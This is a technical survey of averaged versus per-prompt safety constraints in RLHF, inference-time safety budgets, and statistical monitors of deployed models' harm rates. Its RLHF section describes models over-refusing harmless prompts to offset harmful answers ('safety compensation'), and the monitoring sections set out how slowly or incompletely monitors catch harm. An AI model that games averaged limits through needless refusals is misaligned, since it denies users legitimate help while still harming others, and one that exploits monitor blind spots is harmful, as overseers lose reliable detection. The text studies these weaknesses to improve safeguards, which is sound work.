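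A rising ceiling on total harm prevents an early burst of harm, but unused budget still accumulates and can allow a late burst. A designer can prevent both by giving each period its own budget and letting any remainder expire. This requires only one counter, which resets at the start of each period.

The main drawback is lost reward when opportunities arrive unevenly over time. Suppose a clinic has a harm budget of 8 for four weeks, and each urgent case it treats brings one unit of reward and one of harm. Cases cannot wait until the next week. In the table, they arrive either early (6, 2, 0 and 0 per week) or late (0, 0, 2 and 6).

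| Rule | Treated if cases come early | Treated if cases come late | Most harm allowed in week 1 | Most harm allowed in any week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ceilings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the total so far | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Separate budget of 2 each week | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Separate budgets still allow four harms in quick succession, two at the end of one week and two at the start of the next.

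A less strict version keeps more of the reward. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the learner a "spending plan" with an amount for each round. The plan limits only expected spending, and the learner may depart from it as long as the overall budget holds, so heavy early spending is still possible.

Strict budgets for short periods also require more knowledge at the start. With a total budget of 100 and at most one unit of harm per round, the learner can try anything in the first 100 rounds. If the first ceiling is below one unit, the learner needs an action already known to be safe, as under a per-round guarantee. Suppose any dose of a drug might cause a severe reaction, which counts as one unit of harm, and the ceiling starts at zero and rises by 0.01 per patient. The program then cannot give the drug to anyone before patient 100, because a single reaction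 would exceed the limit.

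## How are safety constraints averaged when language models are trained?

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to harm added up over time. In language-model training, the limit usually applies to harm averaged over many prompts, the questions and instructions that users type, so a safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a constraint on harm. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless answers a negative one.

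Their original goal was a cost $C(x,y)$ of at most zero for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ that the language model might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the expected cost instead:

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

The margin $d$ was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be at most −3. Later work kept this form, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

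Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a penalty weight $\lambda$ on cost, as in the primal-dual method. After each update of the language model, the weight changes by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C.$$

Dai and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 1 or 0.5, so training penalized harm from the first update. But if $\lambda$ falls during a safe period, it recovers slowly, because each change in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$. With their later step size of 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the limit, $\lambda$ takes about 46 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1. Adding $\alpha J_C$ directly to $\lambda$ at each update would take five.

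Human reviewers labelled 53.08% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as harmful before training with this method and 2.45% after three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and trained it on prompts that exposed its weaknesses, which may explain some of the improvement.

### How over-caution offsets harm

Suppose the training set has 90 harmless prompts and 10 dangerous ones, and the limit on average cost is zero. The model answers the dangerous prompts harmfully throughout training. Halfway through, it starts to refuse the harmless prompts or heavily qualify its answers to them, which lowers the cost scores of those responses.

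| | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each answer to a harmless prompt | −1 | −2 |
| Cost of each answer to a dangerous prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.3 | −0.6 |

In the second half, the model meets the limit because the limit applies to an average over prompts, although its ten harmful answers are as bad as before. Averaging over time as well gives −0.15 for the whole run, which also hides the violation in the first half. Strong violation, which uses each policy's expected cost, would count the excess of 0.3 in the first half but nothing in the second.

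A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. If the over-cautious answers scored −5, the average would be −3.3, which meets even Safe RLHF's later limit of −3. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. With the second-half scores in the table, the model meets a limit of zero only if less than a seventh of the prompts are dangerous. A model that meets the limit in training can therefore exceed it in use because its users send dangerous prompts more often.

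*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "safety compensation". In the paper's experiments, Llama 3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, far below the limit of zero, but 23% of its answers still had a positive cost.

### A limit for each prompt

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. This is the idea behind hard violation, applied across prompts instead of rounds. Each update has three steps:

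1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model divides the answers into safe and unsafe ones.
2. For safe answers, training increases only helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it also reduces cost, with penalty weight $\lambda$.
3. The weight rises in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum. It never falls.

An extremely cautious answer therefore cannot offset a harmful one. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 and the cost model evaluated partly different sets of prompts, so the two safety columns are not directly comparable.

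| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama, RePO also lowered the average cost a lot, so part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. The Alpaca results are better evidence for the per-prompt penalty, because the average costs were similar and the share of unsafe answers still fell from 9.4% to 3.9%. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that met the average limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts. Training with the average limit made it no safer, whereas RePO reduced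 the number of unsafe answers.

RePO uses the same penalty weight for every unsafe answer. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training prompt its own weight, which rises while the model breaks that prompt's limit and can fall once the model meets it. They set a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each harmless one. The maximum directly prevents the over-caution that makes compensation possible.

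In tests on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the method gave an average violation of 0.09 in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. A cost model rated 96% of the answers to a set of safety prompts harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two settings of the average limit. The 78% setting also varied widely between runs and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions much more. In a separate search-ranking task, tightening the average limit barely changed the largest violations.

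The 96% is only as reliable as the cost model that produced it. Dai and colleagues, who trained that model, found that it correctly classified 85.83% of answers as safe or unsafe. Prompts outside the training data also have no weights of their own. Hounie and colleagues found that the benefits carried over to new prompts, but they did not prove a bound for them.

### Limiting the share of bad cases

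A limit on every prompt can be too strict if some prompts are mislabelled or conflict with the task. Hounie and colleagues let the model exceed individual limits with a penalty. In their tests, the share of harmless answers then fell from 96% to 77% or 60%, depending on how lightly they penalized the exceptions.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead limit the share of safety examples on which a model may get worse when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. For each example, they measure how much the log-probability of the desired safe answer drops. An average limit of 0.05 would allow a drop of 1 on 4% of the examples if the rest stayed the same. Their limit allows a drop of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

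Gradient-based training cannot use a simple count of bad examples, because the count jumps when an example crosses the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a continuous function that is never smaller than the count. With their settings, the resulting constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\Delta_i) \le 0.005,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the drop for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. Improvements on some examples therefore cannot offset drops on others. One example in a hundred could still drop by 0.5 if no other example got worse.

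Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on two Qwen 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main tests, harmful examples made up half of the fine-tuning data, and the method consistently outperformed existing defences. Training is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the calculations are exact and cover all safety examples. In practice the method uses small random batches, so it may exceed the limit, and they suggest an extra margin to make this less likely.

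Two related methods keep some form of averaging. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that improves the average over only the worst fraction of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee the probability that the trained model meets its limit, and adds such a guarantee. Greater confidence that the average cost is below zero still gives little assurance about any single prompt.

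### Carrying a budget through the text

A developer can also enforce a limit while the model writes, without retraining it. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapt the remaining-budget method of *Sauté RL* to text. Their system, InferenceGuard, starts each answer with a safety budget $z_0$ of 10 and updates it after every token (a word or part of a word):

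$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the token's safety cost and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The system generates several possible continuations, each a short block of tokens. A small neural network predicts whether each continuation will lead to a finished answer with budget left, and how good that answer will be. The system keeps the best continuations, gives a large penalty to those likely to run out of budget, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

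Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability 1. The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The cost model is correct. If it gives a harmful sentence a cost of zero, the sentence uses no budget.
- Costs are never negative. With signed scores like those in Safe RLHF, harmless sentences would refill the budget and could offset a harmful one later in the same answer.
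- A policy exists that never exhausts the budget.
- The system finds an optimal policy. In practice it samples a limited number of continuations, and all of them may be unsafe.

In tests, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. Methods with a fixed penalty weight sometimes had a reasonable average cost, but all exceeded the budget on some answers. These percentages measure how many answers satisfy the cost model, and people might judge the same answers differently. Ji and colleagues leave the study of deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards to future work.

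Each answer has its own budget, so low harm in one answer cannot offset high harm in another. The budget does not limit total harm over time, because every new answer starts with another 10 units. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it calibrates a trade-off between reward and cost instead of tracking a budget for each answer.

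### Which violations reach users?

During ordinary training, nobody outside the developer's organisation sees most harmful answers. The cost model scores them, and the developer eventually discards the intermediate versions of the model. But some people read harmful text, including the annotators who labelled answers for Safe RLHF. A model that can act on real systems during training could also cause harm before release.

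Averaging over training time matters little to users if the developer releases one fixed version that has passed a separate test, but averaging over prompts still affects them. In the earlier example, the released model would keep answering the same ten dangerous prompts harmfully until the developer changed it. The violations would be concentrated on those prompts and the people who use them.

A model that keeps learning while in use also exposes users to its intermediate versions. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping every version within the limit, including the slightly altered versions it uses to find the next improvement. The method subtracts a margin for error from the estimated distance to the limit and adds a penalty that grows without bound as this distance approaches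 zero. It also keeps each update small enough that the distance cannot shrink by more than half. With high probability, no version breaks the limit if training starts from a safe model and the method's other assumptions hold.

They compared the new method with a primal-dual method on Qwen2.5-3B over 300 updates. The primal-dual method exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its versions, or about 130 per run, while the new method never exceeded it by their estimates. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the new method and to 2.94 with the primal-dual one. The primal-dual versions that met the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, so a developer who releases only one fixed version might do better to train with the primal-dual method and pick a version that passes a separate safety test. A developer whose users receive every version can't select one this way.

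The safe method needs a great deal of feedback. In the experiment, each run used more than 100 million simulated human judgments to train only eight parameters. The limit is also still an average over prompts, so every version of the model can meet it while giving harmful answers to the same few questions.

In longer conversations, safety constraints can also be averaged across exchanges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a continuing series of exchanges and discounts later ones, so later harm counts for less.

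## What can be certified about a system's harm rate while it runs?

The operator of a running system needs to know how often it causes harm under current conditions, which may differ from training conditions. Statisticians offer two kinds of guarantee. Online conformal prediction adjusts the system's caution after every error so that the long-run error rate settles at a chosen level. Anytime-valid monitoring leaves the system unchanged and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the harm rate exceeds a tolerated level.

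### How a prediction set keeps its average

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a simple version. Suppose the dosing program predicts each patient's blood pressure after treatment, and the designer has 200 past cases:

1. The designer fits a model to 100 of the cases.
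2. The model predicts the other 100, and the designer records the size of each error.
3. For 90% coverage, the designer takes the 91st smallest error, say 12 units.
4. Each new prediction becomes a range of 12 units to either side of the model's estimate.

If new patients come from the same population as the old ones, the range contains the true value with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is poor, because a worse model gets a wider range. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 recorded errors; with fewer, the range is infinite.

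The guarantee fails when the population changes. Gibbs and Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), a method known as ACI. In its simplest form, it widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. If $s_t$ is the distance from the estimate to either end of the range, $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, the update is

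$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha).$$

This is the dual-variable update of the primal-dual method without the floor at zero, so the total excess of misses is again the net change in $s$ divided by the step size, $(s_{T+1} - s_1)/\eta$.

Suppose the model's errors never exceed $D$. When the width parameter $s_t$ is above $D$, the range cannot miss, so it narrows. When $s_t$ is negative, the range is empty and always misses, so it widens. Therefore $s_t$ stays within an interval of length $D + \eta$, and the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(D+\eta)/(\eta T)$. This bound requires no other assumptions about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. The same argument applies to any run of consecutive rounds, so the window violation is at most $D/\eta + 1$.

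The early burst of misses remains. Suppose $D = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.01$, and the model is always off by 0.5. If $s_1 = 0$, the program misses in each of the first 51 rounds and then once every hundred rounds, for a total of 150 misses in 10,000 rounds instead of the permitted 100. If $s_1 = 1$, it doesn't miss for about 5,000 rounds, but its ranges are up to twice as wide as needed.

### A perfect average from useless predictions

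Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, describe a predictor that ignores the data and still achieves the target average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, it outputs the set of all possible answers in the first 9,000 rounds and the empty set in the last 1,000. It is right in exactly 90% of rounds, but its predictions are uninformative and all its misses come at the end. Spreading the empty sets evenly over the run would keep the average close to 90% throughout, but the predictions would be just as useless.

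Bhatnagar and colleagues exclude this predictor by also requiring small regret. Their loss adds $1-\alpha$ for every unit by which $s_t$ is too small and $\alpha$ for every unit by which it is too large. If the model is always off by $D/2$, a fixed $s_t$ of $D/2$ has no loss, and the trivial predictor has a regret of $\alpha(1-\alpha)DT$, or 900 in the example with $D = 1$.

Small regret over the whole run can still hide a bad stretch, so their algorithm, SAOCP, limits regret over every window. It runs several copies of an adaptive rule, each started at a different time, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. In a run of $T$ rounds, regret over any window of $k$ rounds is at most

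$$15D\sqrt{k(\log T + 1)}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and $\alpha = 0.1$, this rules out no outcome in windows shorter than about 2,800 rounds. On 4,227 daily time series, with one of three forecasting models, SAOCP covered 86.9% of outcomes overall. In the worst stretch of 20 predictions, its coverage was off by 21 percentage points on average, or about six misses where the target allows two. An older adaptive method was off by 31 points.

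### What does a tight average cost?

ACI with a fixed step size moves its range after every hit or miss, so the range never settles, even when the data are well behaved. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. They require the average miss rate to stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of $\alpha$ at every $T$, on any data. Under this requirement, when the data are in fact independent draws from one population, the least possible sum of the gaps between each round's miss probability and $\alpha$ is of order $T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}$.

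The table gives the figures for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The last column is for ACI with step sizes that shrink at the rate suited to each $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Permitted deviation in the number of misses | Least total of single-round errors | The same total for ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 | 316 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,162 |

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor's miss count varies by chance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it averages 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that keeps the count within 10 of its target therefore has to make its prediction sets too wide after an unlucky stretch and too narrow after a lucky one. With $\beta = 1$, these single-round errors add up to a constant fraction of $T$.

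Gui and colleagues reach the lowest possible order with an algorithm that uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the count would leave its permitted range. An override that works on any data must output either the set of all possible answers or the empty set, since only these are certain to contain the answer or to miss it. A designer who demands a very exact long-run average therefore gets some of the trivial predictor's behaviour.

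In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) add up the absolute difference between coverage and its target in each round, so too much caution in one round can't offset too little in another. A predictor that outputs either everything or nothing in each round can have perfect average coverage, but its total error over $T$ rounds is at least $\alpha T$.

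This stricter measure requires stronger assumptions. Liang and colleagues assume that observations are independent, though their distribution may drift. Their algorithm keeps its threshold fixed while it checks every recent stretch of rounds for too many or too few misses, and recalibrates when it finds such a stretch. If the distribution changes abruptly $N$ times over $T$ rounds, the total error is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithms, and no method that works from the same scores can do better in the worst case. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$ is 200.

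However, the alarm threshold in the theorem is very high. If a system with a 10% target ran for 9,840 rounds without an alarm and then missed every time, the algorithm would raise an alarm only after about 7,500 consecutive misses. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover lower thresholds.

### Betting against the tolerated rate

An operator who only wants to know whether harm is too frequent can use a simpler method. Ramdas and colleagues describe statistical evidence as the wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets before each output that it will be harmful, at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were exactly the tolerated rate $q$. With $h_t = 1$ for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and a bet of size $b$, wealth changes by

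$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + b\,(h_t - q)\big).$$

If the true rate is at most $q$, expected wealth never rises, so the gambler is unlikely to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge 1/\delta \ \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

A monitor can therefore check after every output and raise an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\delta$, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) explains. The chance that a system within the limit ever sets off the alarm is at most $\delta$, however long it runs.

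Suppose the operator tolerates a harm rate of 1% and a false-alarm probability of 1%, so the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 100. If the true rate is $r$, the best fixed bet, given in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), is

$$b = \frac{r-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

For a true rate of 5%, the best bet is about 4.04. Each harm then multiplies wealth by 5, and each harmless output multiplies it by 0.96. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

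$$0.05\ln 5 + 0.95\ln 0.96 \approx 0.0413$$

per output. Since $\ln 100$ is 4.605, the monitor needs about 112 outputs, which include about 6 harms. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| True harm rate | Effect of one harm on wealth | Outputs before the alarm | Harms before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 5% | × 5 | 112 | 6 |
| 2% | × 2 | 1,180 | 24 |
| 1.5% | × 1.5 | 4,210 | 63 |

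These figures are slightly low because the last harm usually raises wealth above 100, not exactly to it. At a harm rate of 5%, the true average is between 112 and 150 outputs. The smaller the excess over the tolerated rate, the more people the system harms before anyone can be confident that the rate is too high.

The operator does not know the true rate when choosing the bet. If the monitor bets as if the rate were 5% and the true rate is 2%, wealth shrinks on average and the alarm will probably never sound. Betting for 2% is safer because the monitor can still detect a true rate of 5%, after about 184 outputs and 9 harms. The monitor can also split its starting wealth equally between the two bets. One of them then has to grow by a factor of 200, which takes about 128 outputs if the true rate is 5% and about 1,350 if it is 2%.

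Betting separately against every possible harm rate gives a confidence sequence, because the rates not yet rejected form an interval that is valid at all times. An alarm sounds when the whole interval lies above the tolerated rate.

### Harm that begins late

The calculation assumes that the rate was too high from the first output. If the system instead harms exactly 1% of people for 1,000 outputs and then 5%, the gambler who bets for 5% loses steadily during the first 1,000, and wealth typically falls below one billionth of its starting value. After the rate rises, it takes about 710 outputs and 36 harms to raise the alarm, compared with 112 outputs and 6 harms if the rate had been 5% from the start. A long acceptable record therefore makes new harm slower to detect, just as safe rounds offset later harm in a signed total.

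Preventing wealth from falling below 1 removes this delay, just as resetting a balance at zero does, but the monitor loses its lifetime limit on false alarms. With the bet for 5%, any three harms within eight consecutive outputs set off the alarm, and a system causing harm at the tolerated rate will eventually produce such a cluster by chance.

### How much evidence does a certificate of safety need?

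The same method can show that a system is safe if the gambler bets on harmless outputs instead. To show with 99% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, an operator needs at least 459 outputs with no harm, because a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% would have just under a 1% chance of producing such a record. Each harm raises the number of outputs needed. The certificate applies only to the conditions under which the operator collected the outputs.

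*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses such bets to decide when a language model should answer or decline. The model answers only if its confidence score is above a threshold, and the method looks for a threshold at which the answers given meet a target error rate. Across 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target error rate (between 5% and 20%), betting certified a threshold in 80 cases, and a standard fixed-sample bound did so in 51.

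Most of the failures have a simple cause. If a share $\mu$ of all possible answers is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, the model must decline at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the questions. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must decline 15.6% of them to reach 10%. On one set of factual questions, models were wrong 80% of the time and would have had to decline 78%.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one data set and applied them to another. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did ACI at all seven step sizes tested. The version of ACI used there counts a declined question as a harmless round, so a model that declines half of its questions and gets 20% of the others wrong has a recorded error rate of 10%. The result is weak evidence about ACI in general, because the update as printed lowers the threshold after a wrong answer and makes the model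 answer more often. An anytime-valid monitor that received the outcome of every question certified none of the 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it still let the model answer 65% to 97% of the questions.

### Monitoring with few human labels

Wealth can change only when the operator finds out whether an output was harmful, and checking is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human checks with a second model. In their experiments, each time step has four parts:

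1. The second model labels 15 unchecked outputs and estimates the error rate from them.
2. The monitor receives a true label for one further output. The difference between this label and the second model's label corrects the estimate.
3. The monitor computes a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since the start, valid at all times.
4. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the error rate measured before release plus a tolerance.

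The correction removes the second model's bias on average, no matter how inaccurate that model is. With a more accurate second model, the estimates vary less and the alarm goes off earlier.

In one test, a small language model answered questions, and from step 200 the researchers added harder questions that it could not answer correctly. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only true labels did so at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and some further tuning, the alarm came at step 450. In an image-recognition test, the rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. A third method, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm.

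The language model gave about 4,800 answers between step 200, when the harder questions arrived, and the alarm at step 500. The delay was this long even though the experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, of which 20 percentage points covered errors in the running estimate. Lowering those 20 points to 1 would make the delay 2.9 times as long, according to Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for a harmful shift that is present from the start.

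Averaging from the start adds to the delay. The average error rate took 80 steps of harder questions to pass the limit because it included 200 good steps. After 2,000 good steps, the same sudden rise in errors would take about 800 steps, or 12,800 answers, just to push the average past the limit. Zhang and colleagues designed the monitor to detect lasting deterioration, not short bursts.

### Stopping an answer before it is complete

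A monitor can also watch a single answer as the model writes it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple design in which a separate model scores the safety of the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The designer uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the monitor flags at most a chosen share of safe answers. With a limit of 5% and 99 safe examples, the threshold can flag up to four of them.

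This limit applies to each answer separately, so a system that gives a million safe answers may produce 50,000 false alarms, whereas the gambler's 1% covers the whole run.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple monitor with monitors that build a wealth process from the same scores. On mathematical problems, the wealth-based monitors found more of the wrong solutions, but much later. The simple monitor raised its alarms after about half of the steps on average. One wealth-based version exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models tested, at limits of 5% and 10%. That version estimates the distribution of scores from examples, so its guarantee depends on the quality of the estimate.

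The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. When the scoring model was trained on similar examples to recognise harm word by word, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers. When a general-purpose safety model scored attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, they missed more than a fifth of the successful attacks. In mathematics, with false alarms limited to 30%, the monitors found over 90% of wrong solutions using the scoring model, but only about 50% using the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions.

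Monitors that read a model's internal state may be no better at detecting harm than the model's own refusals. In one set of tests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), these monitors caught 22% to 37% of harmful cases. At the same false-alarm rate, none beat the refusals by more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Harms that come before the alarm

A monitor that relies on observed harms can limit false alarms and shorten the delay before an alarm, but it cannot prevent the harms that reveal the problem. Raising an alarm at the first harm would be fast, but a system at the tolerated harm rate of 1% would then have a 63% chance of triggering a false alarm within 100 outputs. With the bet for a 5% harm rate, the monitor can't raise an alarm before the third harm. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can stop an answer before the harmful part appears,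 but only if the safety score falls early enough.

The number of people harmed also depends on what fraction of outputs the operator checks. In the example, the alarm comes after 112 checked outputs. If the operator checks one output in 16 at random, the system produces about 1,800 outputs before the alarm and harms about 90 people instead of 6.

An alarm also has to lead to action, such as shutting the system down or sending its outputs to human reviewers. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) point out that current monitors show that risk is too high but not whether the data, the hardware or the model is the cause, so the operator may not know what to repair.

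Slow feedback adds harm that no choice of bet can reduce. Suppose a dosing program treats 1,000 patients a day, the drug harms 5% of them, and each reaction takes ten days to appear. By the time the first reaction appears, the program has already given about 500 patients a dose that will harm them.

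## What follows if a single harm cannot be undone?

A monitor that needs three harms before it can raise an alarm is useless if the first harm is irreparable. Guarantees on averages fail too. Suppose that in round $t$ the chance of a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair, is $0.01/\sqrt{t}$, provided none has happened before. The risk keeps falling, and the sum of the risks grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, the usual rate in the theorems on regret and violation. But the learner has to get through every round, so its chances of doing so multiply:

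$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{t}}\Big) \approx e^{-0.02\sqrt{T}}.$$

| Rounds | Average risk per round | Sum of the risks | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 20 | 2 in a billion |

The chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the sum of the risks, not their average. If the risk were $0.01/t^2$ instead, the sum would never exceed 0.017, and that chance would stay above 98% however long the run lasted.

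Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the usual goal of sublinear regret with "subconstant" regret, which means that total regret must approach zero as $T$, the planned length of the run, grows. Total risk cannot shrink during a run, but a learner that plans for a longer run can keep the total lower by using more cautious settings from the first round.

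### Traps

No learner can guarantee that it will avoid irreversible harm by trial and error alone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. In the first world, action $a$ earns 1 per round, while action $b$ leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no way out. In the second world, the actions are swapped. The learner must choose in round 1 without evidence. If it picks $a$ with probability $p$, then over $T$ rounds it loses about $(1-p)T$ on average in the first world and $pT$ in the second, so in one of them it loses at least half of what it could have earned.

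Most theorems in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can recover from every state, and others that it returns to the start after each episode. Still others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent in a trap then accumulates no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that meet this last standard, meaning that they eventually act as well as possible from their current position in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it might otherwise miss a rare opportunity. It follows that every event either happens at some point or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction,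 the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no behaviour earns near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such behaviour could stop exploring.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the learner ask for help. In each round it sees a situation $x_t$, such as a patient's record, and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, the learner's regret is the difference between two chances of surviving the whole run:

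$$\text{Regret}(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t, m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Unlike learners that need a known safe action at the start, it has no information about the safety of its actions until it makes a query.

To learn from the answers, it must be able to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally,

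$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two situations and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.5 and two patients differ by 0.02, giving the second patient the dose that the mentor chose for the first adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee only ensures that the learner avoids catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 rounds, and the learner's chance can be slightly lower.

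### Why asking is not always enough

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges but has a small risk that peaks at $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't show which action is safe in the others.

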